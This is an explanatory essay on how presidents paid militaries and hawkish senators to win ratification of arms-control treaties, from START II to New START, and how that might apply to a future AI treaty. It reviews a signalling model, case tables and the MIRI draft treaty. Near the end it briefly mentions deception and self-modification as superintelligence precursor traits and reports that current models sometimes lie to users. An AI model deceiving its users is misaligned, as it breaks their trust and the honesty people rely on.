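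Many deputies thought the treaty favored the United States. Both countries could meet the limits partly by removing warheads from missiles, but the United States could later put its warheads back, while Russia would have to destroy most of its large missiles. Lev Rokhlin, who chaired the Duma's defense committee until 1998, estimated that Russia would need 500 to 700 new single-warhead missiles just to stay at the level the treaty allowed, at a cost of $40 billion to $50 billion. Others objected to American plans for missile defense or to the expansion of NATO.

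Many deputies also refused to support the treaty until the government presented a plan to maintain and finance Russia's nuclear forces until 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *START II Debate in the Russian Duma* (2000). In December 1998 the Communists delayed the debate because the Duma did not yet have a draft law on financing those forces. Roman Popkovich, Rokhlin's successor, opposed the treaty as it stood but thought conditions in the ratification law could meet his concerns.

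Events unrelated to Russia's missiles caused many of the delays. In the spring of 1998 Yeltsin forced the Duma to accept his choice of prime minister, and angry deputies refused to take up his other priorities. Fewer than 50 attended a meeting that June where the defense and foreign ministers discussed the treaty. The Duma put off the debate again after American and British air strikes on Iraq in December, and when NATO began bombing Yugoslavia, it canceled a vote planned for April 1999.

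Russia's military leaders mostly supported the treaty. Igor Sergeyev, the defense minister, had commanded the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate the land-based missiles. He and Vladimir Yakovlev, his successor there, argued that Russia could not afford to keep its forces at START I levels. Those forces would shrink anyway as old missiles wore out, and the treaty would at least make the United States reduce its own. A 1997 protocol had also moved the deadline for eliminating weapons to the end of 2007, and officials said many of the Russian weapons would have reached the end of their service lives by then.

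In December 1999 the Communists lost ground in parliamentary elections and Yeltsin resigned. His successor, Vladimir Putin, made the treaty a priority, and the Duma approved it on April 14, 2000, by 288 votes to 131. That would have narrowly met the American two-thirds rule, though Putin did not need that many votes. Many observers credited his reputation for toughness and his good relations with the military, which suggests the political change mattered more than the spending conditions.

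### What the Russian law required

The Duma put its conditions into the ratification law, which the Federation of American Scientists' *START II* prints in translation. The law called for "stable and primary financing" of the strategic nuclear forces. The government also had to keep those forces ready for combat, preserve the laboratories and factories that supported them, and improve Russia's means of monitoring American compliance. These last demands resemble the American safeguards of 1963, though Russian legislators had their own reasons for them while the whole defense budget was collapsing.

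The law required the president to approve a program for developing the strategic forces and present it to parliament within two months, but it did not specify an amount of funding. Each year the government would report on the state of those forces, including their finances, and parliament would help decide how much to spend on research, new weapons and repairs.

Russian legislators also wanted to avoid paying for hundreds of new missiles. If Russia and the United States did not conclude a further treaty by the end of 2003, the president would have to consult parliament about what to do with START II, according to the Arms Control Association's *START II Resolution of Ratification*. Clinton and Yeltsin had agreed to aim for 2,000 to 2,500 warheads in the next treaty, which Russia could match more cheaply. The legislators' condition was partly a demand for less spending, which no American senator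 made in return for a vote on New START.

### What the forces received

Putin signed the law on May 4, and it took effect two days later, so the program was due in early July. It had still not appeared by September. *Reforming Nukes* (2000), an editorial in the English digest of the Russian journal *Yaderny Kontrol*, reported, citing its sources, that Putin had neither approved the program nor sent it to parliament.

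Meanwhile, the generals were fighting over the budget. In July Anatoly Kvashnin, the chief of the General Staff, publicly proposed cutting land-based missile launchers from 756 to 150 and spending more on conventional forces, which were struggling in Chechnya. Sergeyev called the plan "criminal stupidity". On August 11, less than four months after the Duma's vote, Putin's Security Council reportedly decided to move money from the rocket forces to conventional weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ready to Reduce to 1,500 Warheads*.

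In *The Fate of Russian Nuclear Weapons*, Sokov (2000) saw the outcome as a cautious compromise in which both men lost. Sergeyev said that Russia would not remove any missile before its service life ended. But the decision clearly did not give strategic forces the priority that the law had called for.

Missile production shows the same shortage of money. Yakovlev announced in 1998 that Russia would field 20 to 30 new Topol-M missiles a year for three years. Russia fielded ten in 1998, ten in 1999 and six in 2000, the year it ratified START II, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Deploys Six Topol-M Long-Range Missiles*.

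The government had a legal excuse for some of this. Parliament had decided that START II could take effect only after the United States approved several related agreements, including two on missile defense, and the US Senate had not approved them. An aide to the Duma's defense committee explained in the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies' *Draft Federal Budget of 2001* (2000) that the budget therefore could not fund the treaty's implementation. Most of the law's financing clauses described what the government should do while carrying out the treaty, but the two-month deadline ran from the law itself. START II never took effect, and Russia abandoned it in June 2002, a day after the United States left the ABM Treaty.

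The Russian case is weak evidence of a bargain with the military. Sergeyev and Yakovlev already supported START II, and the rocket forces were receiving almost a fifth of the defense budget before parliament approved the treaty. The demand for money came from deputies, who got a written condition that Putin soon disregarded.

An analysis published by the Acronym Institute suggested that Kvashnin might have to "pay" the navy and air force for backing him in his quarrel with Sergeyev by giving their nuclear programs more money. That would have been closer to a side payment, but the deal would have concerned the defense budget rather than the treaty.

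Russian legislators used the same approach with New START. The Moscow Times' *Duma Tackles New START* (January 2011) reported that the Russian ratification bill emphasized modernizing nuclear forces, as the US Senate had done weeks earlier. The Duma gave the bill its first approval two days after the Senate's vote, so it may have been responding to the Senate as much as protecting Russia's military.

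### Soviet and Chinese military consent

The Communist Party's leaders decided on treaties in private and the legislature approved them as a formality, so Soviet officers did not need to persuade a parliament. From the SALT talks onward, the Defense Ministry and the General Staff helped prepare Soviet negotiating positions, so they could object before their government signed a treaty. If officers received weapons programs in return for accepting a limit, an outsider would have trouble telling those programs from ones the leadership already planned to fund.

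There is some evidence that a determined leader could overrule the military. During the negotiations for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Gorbachev agreed to give up the SS-23, a new missile that Soviet officers considered too short-ranged to be covered. Some officers resented the concession for years.

China's decision on the nuclear test ban is harder to interpret. It carried out its last announced test in July 1996 and signed the treaty that September, so its weapons scientists, like France's, finished a round of tests first. They may have consented only on that condition, or the leadership may have wanted the data for its own reasons. Officers in neither country testified publicly about treaties as the Joint Chiefs did. Historians of Soviet policy have memoirs and some archives, but China has published very little about how its military and leaders settled such questions.

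## Why the price is paid, and which programs the treaties caused

The Senate approved George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty unanimously in 2003 without demanding new weapons in return. Seven years later, Obama promised a costly modernization program to get a similar treaty approved. Kreps and colleagues built a mathematical model to explain such differences. They argue that senators suspect a dovish president of accepting unsafe treaties, so such a president must win over a defense expert in the Senate who can vouch for the agreement.

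### How the model works

In the model, each country divides its resources between its military and everything else. The home country spends a share mD on its military, and its rival spends a share mF. Every politician at home scores the outcome with the same formula:

(1 − mD) + γ · mD / (mD + mF)

The first part, 1 − mD, is what the country has left for other uses. The fraction mD / (mD + mF) is its share of the two countries' combined military effort, which represents its influence abroad. The number γ (gamma) measures how much a politician values that influence, which is higher for hawks than for doves.

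A treaty reduces both countries' military effort, but the rival might cheat. The president and the endorser know whether it will, but the pivotal senator does not. The president proposes a treaty, the endorser decides whether to support it, and the pivotal senator then votes.

A moderately hawkish president would not give up weapons unless the rival was going to do the same, so the proposal is good evidence that the treaty is safe, and the senator can vote for it without anyone's endorsement. (An extreme hawk would not offer enough to get a treaty at all.) But a very dovish president would want to cut military spending whether or not the rival complied. The senator can't tell whether such a president is proposing the treaty because it is safe or as an excuse to cut spending. If the senator always voted yes, the president would have an incentive to propose unsafe treaties too, so the senator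 has to reject some safe ones.

A senator who can't tell whether a treaty is safe can rely on an endorser who would never support an unsafe one. But defense experts in Congress tend to be hawkish, and a hawkish endorser may refuse a cut that the senator would accept if they knew it was safe. The president then has to choose between a small cut that the endorser supports and a larger one that the Senate may reject. A side payment to the endorser can win support for the larger cut.

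Kreps and colleagues argue that an endorsement the president has paid for can still be credible, because the price is informative. An endorser who knows that the rival will cheat wants much more in return, so a modest price suggests that the treaty is safe. This also explains why the president deals with the endorser instead of paying the pivotal senator directly. The senator doesn't know whether the treaty is safe, and would want an offer so large that no president with an unsafe treaty would match it.

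The argument requires senators to see the payment and judge whether it is modest. That was difficult in 2010, because the size of the funding increase for the weapons complex depended on which baseline was used.

### A worked example

Suppose each country devotes 0.2 of its resources to its military, and a treaty reduces the rival's share to 0.15. Let γ be 0.3 for the president, 0.8 for the pivotal senator and 1.2 for the endorser.

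Before the treaty, the senator's score is 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2/0.4 = 1.2. Once the rival has cut to 0.15, the senator's score is still 1.2 if the home country's effort falls to about 0.081, because 0.919 + 0.8 × 0.081/0.231 is also about 1.2. The senator will therefore accept a cut of up to about 0.119. The endorser starts with a score of 1.4 and is no worse off as long as effort stays above about 0.111, so the endorser will accept a cut of up to about 0.089.

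The senator can't rely on the president's word, because the president would want to cut by about 0.138 under the treaty and by about 0.155 even if the rival cut nothing.

Suppose the rival insists on a cut of 0.119. The endorser will want about 0.030 of that back, roughly a quarter, as military effort that the treaty permits, so the country's total effort will fall by only 0.089. If the endorser knew that the rival would stay at 0.2, it would want the full 0.119 back. The compensation would then be about four times as large, and the senator would have good reason to vote no.

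The president in this example is an extreme dove who would want a slightly larger military after the rival cut its own. Kreps and colleagues rule out such preferences in their formal appendix, but allowing them doesn't change the senator's or the endorser's limits.

If the rival would settle for a cut of 0.089, the president could sign that treaty and pay nothing, and total military effort would be the same. Paying makes sense only if the rival demands the deeper cut or the president wants credit for it. The credit may matter, since voters are more likely to hear about a treaty than about the spending promises that got it approved.

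A more dovish president usually gives the endorser more compensation. In the appendix, where compensation can be anything the endorser values, the president's best choice is the cut preferred by someone with a γ halfway between the president's and the endorser's. That cut gets deeper as the president becomes more dovish, and the endorser wants more in return for supporting it. If it is smaller than the largest cut the endorser would accept without compensation, as it is with the numbers above, the president does best to propose that largest uncompensated cut.

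Political polarization increases the compensation needed in two ways. It puts a Democratic president further from the pivotal senator, and it gives the other party more to gain from defeating any treaty the president signs. If defeating the treaty is worth an extra 0.02 to both the senator and the endorser, the senator's limit drops from 0.119 to 0.100 and the endorser's from 0.089 to about 0.075. For a treaty that requires a cut of 0.1, the compensation then more than doubles, from about 0.011 to 0.025. Kreps and colleagues expect Democratic presidents to turn to executive agreements in response.

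### Two pairs of treaties

Kreps and colleagues compare SALT I with SALT II, and the Moscow Treaty with New START. In each pair, a Republican president signed the earlier agreement and a Democrat signed the later one.

Nixon faced less opposition than Carter from the start. By January 1972 his administration was hearing that no more than 20 senators would oppose an agreement. During the Moscow summit his aide Alexander Haig predicted trouble from the Republican right but added that "they have nowhere else to go". Even Henry Jackson settled for his amendment about the next treaty. The administration also purged the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, partly to please the hawks, but the purge suited Nixon's own views.

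Carter made a concession to Jackson too, letting Jackson's protégé Edward Rowny represent the Joint Chiefs at the SALT II talks. Rowny resigned just before the signing, and Jackson opposed the treaty anyway. According to the Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979), the Carter administration was reusing many of the Nixon administration's arguments for SALT I. If so, weaker arguments do not explain why Carter had to offer more than Nixon.

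The Moscow Treaty took only five months to negotiate, and Bush signed it in May 2002. Each country had to reduce its deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 within a decade, but neither had to destroy any. The treaty relied on START I for inspections. John Kerry called it "as flimsy a treaty as the United States Senate has ever considered". His proposal to strengthen verification failed by 50 votes to 45. The critics were mostly Democrats who wanted a stronger agreement but preferred a weak one to nothing, so Bush didn't have to offer them anything. The Joint Chiefs also supported the treaty.

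New START had a lower limit than the Moscow Treaty, but it counted each bomber as carrying only one warhead, so by some counts the Moscow Treaty required deeper cuts. Michael McFaul, who worked for Obama's National Security Council, told Kreps that Bush could have asked senators to trust him, whereas they "did not trust that Obama had made the best, smartest deal he could". Jeff Sessions, a Republican senator from Alabama, said openly that a president who believed in eliminating nuclear weapons would not be an effective negotiator, which is almost exactly the suspicion in the model.

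Both comparisons support the model, but the cases differed in more than the presidents' reputations. Relations with Moscow were worse under the Democratic presidents. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan while Carter was seeking votes, and Russia had invaded Georgia two years before the vote on New START. New START also had a new inspection system for senators to examine.

Bush may also have satisfied the hawks by leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, so that the United States could deploy missile defenses. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) notes that he signed the Moscow Treaty a month before the United States left. Bush wanted missile defenses himself, so they weren't a concession to win votes, but Republican senators had little left to ask for.

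Sam Nunn fits the model less well. Kreps and colleagues use a general left-right score, based on voting records, to measure how hawkish each senator was, and it puts Nunn slightly to the left of the pivotal senator. In the model, an endorser in that position supports the treaty without compensation, but Nunn asked for billions of dollars. The most likely explanation is that he was more hawkish on defense than on other issues, which would make the score a poor measure here.

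Democratic presidents don't always compensate the military for a treaty, either. President Johnson signed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, and the Senate approved it 88 to 0. It banned nuclear weapons from places where neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had put any. The amount of compensation seems to depend on how much the military has to give up as well as on who signs the treaty.

### What the model leaves out

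The model leaves out the military, although much of the compensation in 1963 and 1972 went to the Joint Chiefs. They could probably serve as the endorser in the model.

The rival in the model makes a fixed concession and doesn't react to the side payment. A real foreign government might refuse to cut its own forces if the United States promised new weapons, though Kreps and colleagues found no sign that Moscow objected to the spending Carter and Obama offered. The rival's leader may also face opposition at home. Soviet officials privately told the Carter administration that Brezhnev had "spilled political blood" to reach an earlier accord on long-range weapons. If both leaders have to compensate their own hawks, each country will undo part of its cut.

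A president could also use a hawkish Senate to demand better terms from the rival, and offer senators those terms instead of spending. Kreps and colleagues doubt that this removes the need for compensation, because an endorser can always ask for more after the signing.

The model also assumes that the treaty and the payment either both take effect or both fail, which was seldom true. Carter and Clinton paid without getting ratification, and funding after the New START vote fell short of what had been promised. A president often has to announce the money before the vote and can't easily take it back, which gives an endorser less reason to keep a promise of support.

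Four agreements are too few to settle the question, especially when all four involve the same two countries. The model's most useful prediction is that presidents will have to offer more compensation when senators distrust them, and the cases under other Democratic presidents broadly fit it. Kennedy had to offer public assurances in 1963, and the Senate rejected Clinton's test-ban treaty in 1999 even with the safeguards.

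### Influence over the terms

*Politics over Promise* (Miller 1984) examines how the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies negotiate over what to propose before a president signs anything. The armed services have a strong position in these talks because the president will need their support later. Miller argues that the Chiefs have usually supported the treaties that reached the Senate because they had already removed the parts they could not accept.

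If Miller is right, the largest concession may be a limit left out of the treaty. His main examples are a full test ban and a ban on multiple warheads. He thinks Kennedy gave up the full test ban because the Chiefs opposed it. Nixon and Kissinger did not seriously pursue the ban on multiple warheads in SALT I because, he writes, they felt that winning over Laird and the Chiefs would require too much. The reference article *Arms Control and Disarmament* adds cruise missiles as an example, and argues that officials often refused to limit new weapons while the United States had a temporary lead in them.

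These examples are not quite as clear as Miller suggests. Khrushchev's refusal to accept enough inspections also stood in the way of a full test ban, and Kissinger blamed the Soviet Union for the lack of progress on multiple warheads. But Miller's account explains how the military can limit a treaty's scope, which the model does not. Kreps and colleagues take that scope as given and ask what the president conceded to get the treaty approved. If the military has already narrowed the treaty, the later concessions may look small even though the president has given up a great deal.

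Miller also describes compensation much like that in the model. He writes that internal critics "will usually have to be paid for their public support", and cites Laird's demands in 1972. His two kinds of concession can partly replace each other. A president who protects the military's favorite programs in the treaty text may need to offer less afterward, and one who restricts them will probably have to offer more elsewhere. Miller concludes that any agreement able to survive the whole process would be modest. He suggests relying more on unilateral steps and quiet consultations, which involve fewer people with the power to object.

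New weapons can also serve purposes unrelated to ratification. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) describes recent scholarship arguing that Washington's aims in SALT were much more competitive than the usual emphasis on stability suggests. On that view, the United States limited the weapons in which the Soviet Union was gaining so that it could compete in areas where it was ahead. Trident and the cruise missile would then be part of the agreement's purpose rather than concessions made to win military support for it. Cameron, in an essay on the history of arms control, stresses that American officials also had to preserve their commitments to defend allies, who might have found a limit on American forces more alarming if the remaining forces were aging.

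A treaty can also attract support from people who want different things. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that supporters of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty promoted disarmament, stability and American advantage at once. A president with a coalition like that may need fewer side payments, because some hawks already see the treaty as useful.

### Whether treaties lull or stimulate

Opponents of arms control have long argued that treaties "lull" democracies into spending too little on defense. The Joint Chiefs had this in mind when they warned of euphoria in 1963. In the 1980s the writer Norman Podhoretz predicted that treaties with Moscow would lead to "cutbacks by the democratic side and increases on the totalitarian side", according to Arms Control Wonk's *Lulling and Stifling* (2014). If treaties do have this effect, side payments may simply offset the cuts that a treaty would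 cause.

Dodge (2026) makes a recent version of the case in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, arguing that the United States keeps even to the "spirit" of agreements while its adversaries ignore them when they become inconvenient. Her best example is the nuclear test ban, which the United States has continued to observe although the Senate rejected it. She also blames the halt in American nuclear modernization after the Cold War on hopes for arms control.

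The timing weakens both examples. The United States stopped testing in 1992, four years before Clinton signed the treaty. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2021) attributes part of the sharp fall in military spending and nuclear arsenals in the 1990s to lower tensions and Russia's economic crisis. The United States and Russia also eliminated thousands of warheads outside any treaty. With the Soviet threat largely gone, Congress would surely have wanted savings even without an agreement.

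The 1970s are a better test, because the rivalry continued after SALT I. Miller reports that the number of deployed American warheads doubled between 1971 and 1980 while the Soviet number tripled. The United States fitted its missiles with more warheads, modernized its bombers and developed a new generation of weapons. Nixon may have been right that euphoria made Congress less generous, but the buildup continued.

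*Superpower Arms Control* (Carnesale and Haass, 1987) collects case studies to test common beliefs about arms-control agreements, including the claim that they lull the United States into spending less. *Foreign Affairs* summarized the book's evidence on that claim as "quite the contrary". Kreps and colleagues cite Sean Lynn-Jones's chapter in the book when they say that governments expect arms control to stimulate effort in areas the treaty leaves open.

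Claims that treaties stimulated weapons programs can also be overstated. Scoville (1977) wrote that after 1963 both superpowers tested underground at a higher rate than before the test ban. The American figures support this only if the pre-ban period includes the moratorium of 1958 to 1961. Arms Control Wonk attributes more than 700 underground tests to the 1963 safeguards, although underground testing was already under way.

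*Arms control agreements*, a University of Rochester thesis, examined treaties from 1816 to 1987. Military spending tended to fall shortly before countries signed a treaty limiting weapons, stayed restrained for about three years afterward, and then returned to a pattern of buildup. This partly supports both sides, since spending fell as the lulling argument predicts, but the drop did not last. The pattern doesn't prove that treaties caused either change, because governments may sign treaties when they already want to save money, and rivalries often outlast the agreements.

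A limit can also redirect spending without any bargain. After 1922, several navies that could not build more battleships used the money for cruisers. The European Parliamentary Research Service points out that multiple warheads let both superpowers make up for limits on missile numbers. Military planners would have had reason to add warheads even if every senator had supported SALT I. Spending on permitted weapons after a treaty therefore does not by itself show that a compensation deal caused it.

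The lulling argument is also politically connected to the case for side payments, because a senator who expects a treaty to weaken support for defense has a sincere reason to demand spending in advance. That may be why similar safeguards appeared in 1963, 1990 and 1995, and why presidents could accept them without seeming to buy votes.

### Separating causes from coincidences

The Arms Control Association's *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization* criticizes people who look back from a successful negotiation, find earlier spending on weapons, and conclude that the spending produced the agreement. The opposite mistake, attributing all the spending that followed a treaty to the treaty, is just as easy to make. A fairer test of whether a treaty caused a program is to ask what the government had planned before the bargaining began, what changed during it, and whether anyone was trying to cut the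 program.

| Agreement | Recipient | Payment | Already planned? | Delivered? | Did ratification follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London Naval Treaty, Japan, 1930 | The navy | Ships and 14 air groups | Partly, since old ships needed replacing | Yes, but for less money than the navy wanted | Yes |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Joint Chiefs and weapons laboratories | Underground tests, laboratory research, readiness to test, monitoring | Mostly, except readiness for atmospheric tests | Mostly, but readiness declined from 1969 | Yes |
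| SALT I, 1972 | Laird, the Joint Chiefs and hawkish senators | Trident, the B-1, a cruise missile | Trident and the B-1 were, the cruise missile was not | Eventually, after Carter canceled the B-1 and Reagan revived it | Yes |
| SALT II, 1979 | Joint Chiefs and Nunn | The MX missile and faster growth in defense spending | The MX was in development, and Carter had promised 3% growth | Largely | No vote |
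| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1990 | Weapons laboratories and the military | Continued underground tests, laboratory research, readiness | Yes | Testing stopped after two years, research continued | Yes |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1999 vote | Weapons laboratories | Stockpile stewardship and new research facilities | Partly, since testing had already stopped | Largely | No |
| START II, Russia, 2000 | Members of the Duma | Priority funding for nuclear forces | Partly, since new missiles were in production | No | Yes, but the treaty never took effect |
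| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | Nobody | None | – | – | Yes |
| New START, 2010 | Kyl, Corker, Alexander and other senators | $85 billion for the weapons complex and modernization of delivery systems | Mostly | Weapons complex fell short at first, delivery systems grew | Yes |

The amount a president offered doesn't reliably predict whether the treaty passed. Bush paid nothing and his treaty passed unanimously, while Clinton's laboratories received billions and his treaty failed. Presidents offer the most when they expect the most opposition, so the treaties with the largest payments are also the most likely to fail, even if the payments help. A better test would compare two equally unpopular treaties, one with a payment and one without, but no such pair exists.

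The treaties created only a few programs, and these were cheap at first. The clearest examples are the readiness to resume atmospheric tests, which faded within a few years, and the 1972 submarine cruise missile, which became the Tomahawk and might have been developed later even without a treaty.

The laboratories' new facilities are harder to classify. The end of testing in 1992 probably led to the stewardship program, since the laboratories would have needed other ways to check warheads even without a permanent ban. But the treaty helped determine how large and elaborate it became.

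In several cases the bargain brought spending forward or increased it. This happened with the MX missile and the defense budget under SALT II, the nuclear weapons complex under New START, and Japan's naval air groups under the London treaty. The Pentagon sped up Trident months before Laird made it a condition of his support, so the bargain did not cause that acceleration.

For these programs, only the extra money or the earlier date counts as an effect of the treaty. Adding the whole $85 billion to the cost of New START, for example, would greatly exaggerate what Obama conceded. Spending under later presidents is even harder to attribute to the treaty. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) notes that the Trump administration sustained the program Obama had started, and Trump had promised nothing in return for New START.

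Most of the money in these deals protected existing programs. Protection was probably the main effect of the 1963 safeguards on underground testing, and of Laird's conditions on Trident and the B-1. It is a real benefit if the program would otherwise have been cut, and the recipients evidently thought it was worth bargaining for. But it is the hardest effect to prove, and it does not always last, since Carter could cancel the B-1 without breaking any promise of his own.

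## Would ratifying an AI treaty require a similar deal?

No president has asked the Senate to approve a treaty restricting AI, so any estimate of the compensation it would require has to be inferred from the nuclear cases. Those cases suggest that the compensation depends on how much the armed forces must give up and how far senators trust the president who signed the treaty. The AI agreements in place as of December 2026 require the armed forces to give up almost nothing, but a treaty limiting general AI, meaning systems that can do most kinds of intellectual work, could require them to give up a lot.

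### What current agreements and proposals leave to the armed forces

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that companies that train advanced models agreed to monitor what the models can do, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and report to a committee of the board. The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as self-regulation. None of its reported terms limits military use of the models.

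After Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions" (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this will work. American forces would have to change little, because a Pentagon directive already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

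The Paris Call, another November agreement, is a declaration by six countries and ten companies. Its stated aim is to lay "the necessary foundations for safe adoption" of AI (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The companies promised shutdown mechanisms, but a French safety group complained that the text lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). Neither the United States nor China signed it, so it commits neither country's military to anything.

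Two proposals would go much further. In September Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. The bill would also pause work on any system trained with 10²⁵ or more arithmetic operations until a new federal department sets rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

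The Sanders bill would apply to any "person or entity", and the summary mentions no exemption for the armed forces. The bill still might not cover them, because American courts usually presume that "person" in a law excludes the government. The bill is unlikely to pass in a Congress that Republicans control until January 2027, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

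Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote the other proposal, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, to accompany *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on superintelligence. The treaty would ban using more than 10²⁴ operations to train a model, or more than 10²³ to train an existing model further. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into declared facilities, where a new international agency would monitor them continuously. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, they would need about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, so the agency could leave smaller clusters alone.

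The MIRI draft has no standing exemption for armed forces. The agency's council could allow larger training runs, by a two-thirds vote, for purposes such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. The list of purposes is open-ended, so a government could ask for a military exemption, but it would need ten votes if all 15 council members voted.

| Text | Form | Does it limit US forces? | Approval needed in the United States |
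|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary pledge by companies | No | None |
| Trump–Xi understanding | Political commitment | Slightly, and not legally | None |
| Paris Call | Declaration the United States did not sign | No | None |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Ordinary legislation | Unclear | Both houses and the president's signature |
| MIRI draft | Treaty proposed by private researchers | Yes | Two-thirds of the Senate, plus laws to carry it out |

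### What the Pentagon would lose

The American military buys general-purpose AI models from companies that also sell them to the public. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Its talks with Anthropic broke down early in 2026. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon insisted on freedom to use them for "all lawful purposes". Trump then ordered civilian agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

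The dispute suggests that the Pentagon would also resist treaty limits on AI use. It could do without one supplier because it had others, but a treaty would restrict all of them at once.

Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) listed military uses of AI that might need special oversight, including nuclear command and control, intelligence for lethal targeting, cyber operations, autonomous weapons, urgent battlefield decisions and essential logistics. The list suggests that a limit on AI might affect many military activities, but it does not show how much the Pentagon already depends on general models for each task.

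Narrow AI, built for one kind of task, can do some of this work. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2026 was the first to list autonomy separately, at $13.4 billion, including about $9.4 billion for uncrewed aircraft. A drone does not need a general model to recognize vehicles or find its way without satellite signals. A limit on general AI would therefore leave much of this spending unaffected, at least until drones rely on general models to plan their missions.

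The armed forces would also keep the general models they have. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a fuller version of the MIRI proposal, expect countries to continue using existing AI. The military would lose the next generation of models. The limit of 10²⁴ operations is lower than developers used for some well-known models of 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times.

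Having to stop at its current AI models would probably hurt a military most in cyber operations. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers. The military would worry that a rival was secretly training a better model that would find the next flaws first. The Joint Chiefs had a similar fear about secret Soviet nuclear tests in 1963.

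On a strict reading, the Sanders bill could cover models the Pentagon has today. It would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans or to modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Scher and colleagues report that current models sometimes lie to their users.

### The hawkish case against any treaty

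Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He also said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States would keep its lead over China. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that American companies had to stay ahead and that the understanding with Xi would not affect the competition.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, make the argument in more detail. They think China favors AI arms control because it is behind in advanced models and chips and intends to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the rules. They also consider verification almost impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign and an inspector would find no countable difference between the two uses. They want the United States to deny advanced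 chips to its adversaries and develop military AI as fast as possible.

Dodge and Hochberg's verification argument works well against limits on how countries use AI. Nobody could easily check, for example, whether a Chinese officer had really approved a strike that an AI system recommended. The argument works less well against a limit on training, which takes thousands of specialized chips that a few companies make. Dodge and Hochberg want to hold China back by denying it these chips. If the United States can track chips well enough to do that, inspectors could use similar methods to enforce a treaty.

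They do give good reasons to doubt that the tracking works. Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025 over servers that reportedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and at least 11 Chinese organizations tried to use restricted chips through cloud services. But these are arguments against their own policy as well as against a treaty. (By the authors' account, Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the part of the article that covers verification.)

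Dodge and Hochberg ask for nothing in return for accepting a treaty. Senators who share their view would probably vote no whatever the president offered, as Jon Kyl did in 1999 and 2010. The president would aim compensation at senators who worry about China but could imagine a treaty that was safe enough.

### Reasons to expect a high price

According to *Signed but Not Sealed*, by Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, the US Senate's two-thirds rule is the highest bar to ratification among democracies. New START cleared it only narrowly, even though the treaty took little from the military. A limit on general AI would take more, and the armed services have not yet said they could accept one.

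The compensation needed would also depend on who signed the treaty, as Kreps and colleagues' model predicts. If Trump signed a treaty after years of describing AI as a race, Republican senators might trust that he had not given too much away. A later president who had campaigned on slowing AI down would probably have to offer more to win support for the same treaty.

Some terms of the MIRI draft would make the bargaining harder. The Chiefs wanted a quick way out of the 1963 test ban, but under the MIRI draft a country would have to give 12 months' notice to leave. It would then have to put its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment under the agency's control or make them permanently inoperable. These terms are meant to stop a country from leaving the treaty and racing ahead, a sensible aim if superintelligence is as dangerous as the drafters believe. But they would rule out a standby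 capability, one of the military's standard demands, and the Chiefs would presumably want something else in its place.

Senators would also object to how the limits could change. In an emergency, the agency's director could immediately lower the training threshold, and a simple majority of the council could then keep the change in place. The United States would have one of the council's 15 votes and no veto. In 1997 senators insisted on voting on a change to the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, so they would be unlikely to let an international official tighten limits on American forces without a Senate vote.

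The draft would also have member countries approve sales of AI chips to one another by default. If China joined, the United States would struggle to keep its current export controls, which hawks value more than almost any other AI policy. To win the hawks' support, a president might have to promise to keep the controls, which would give China less reason to sign.

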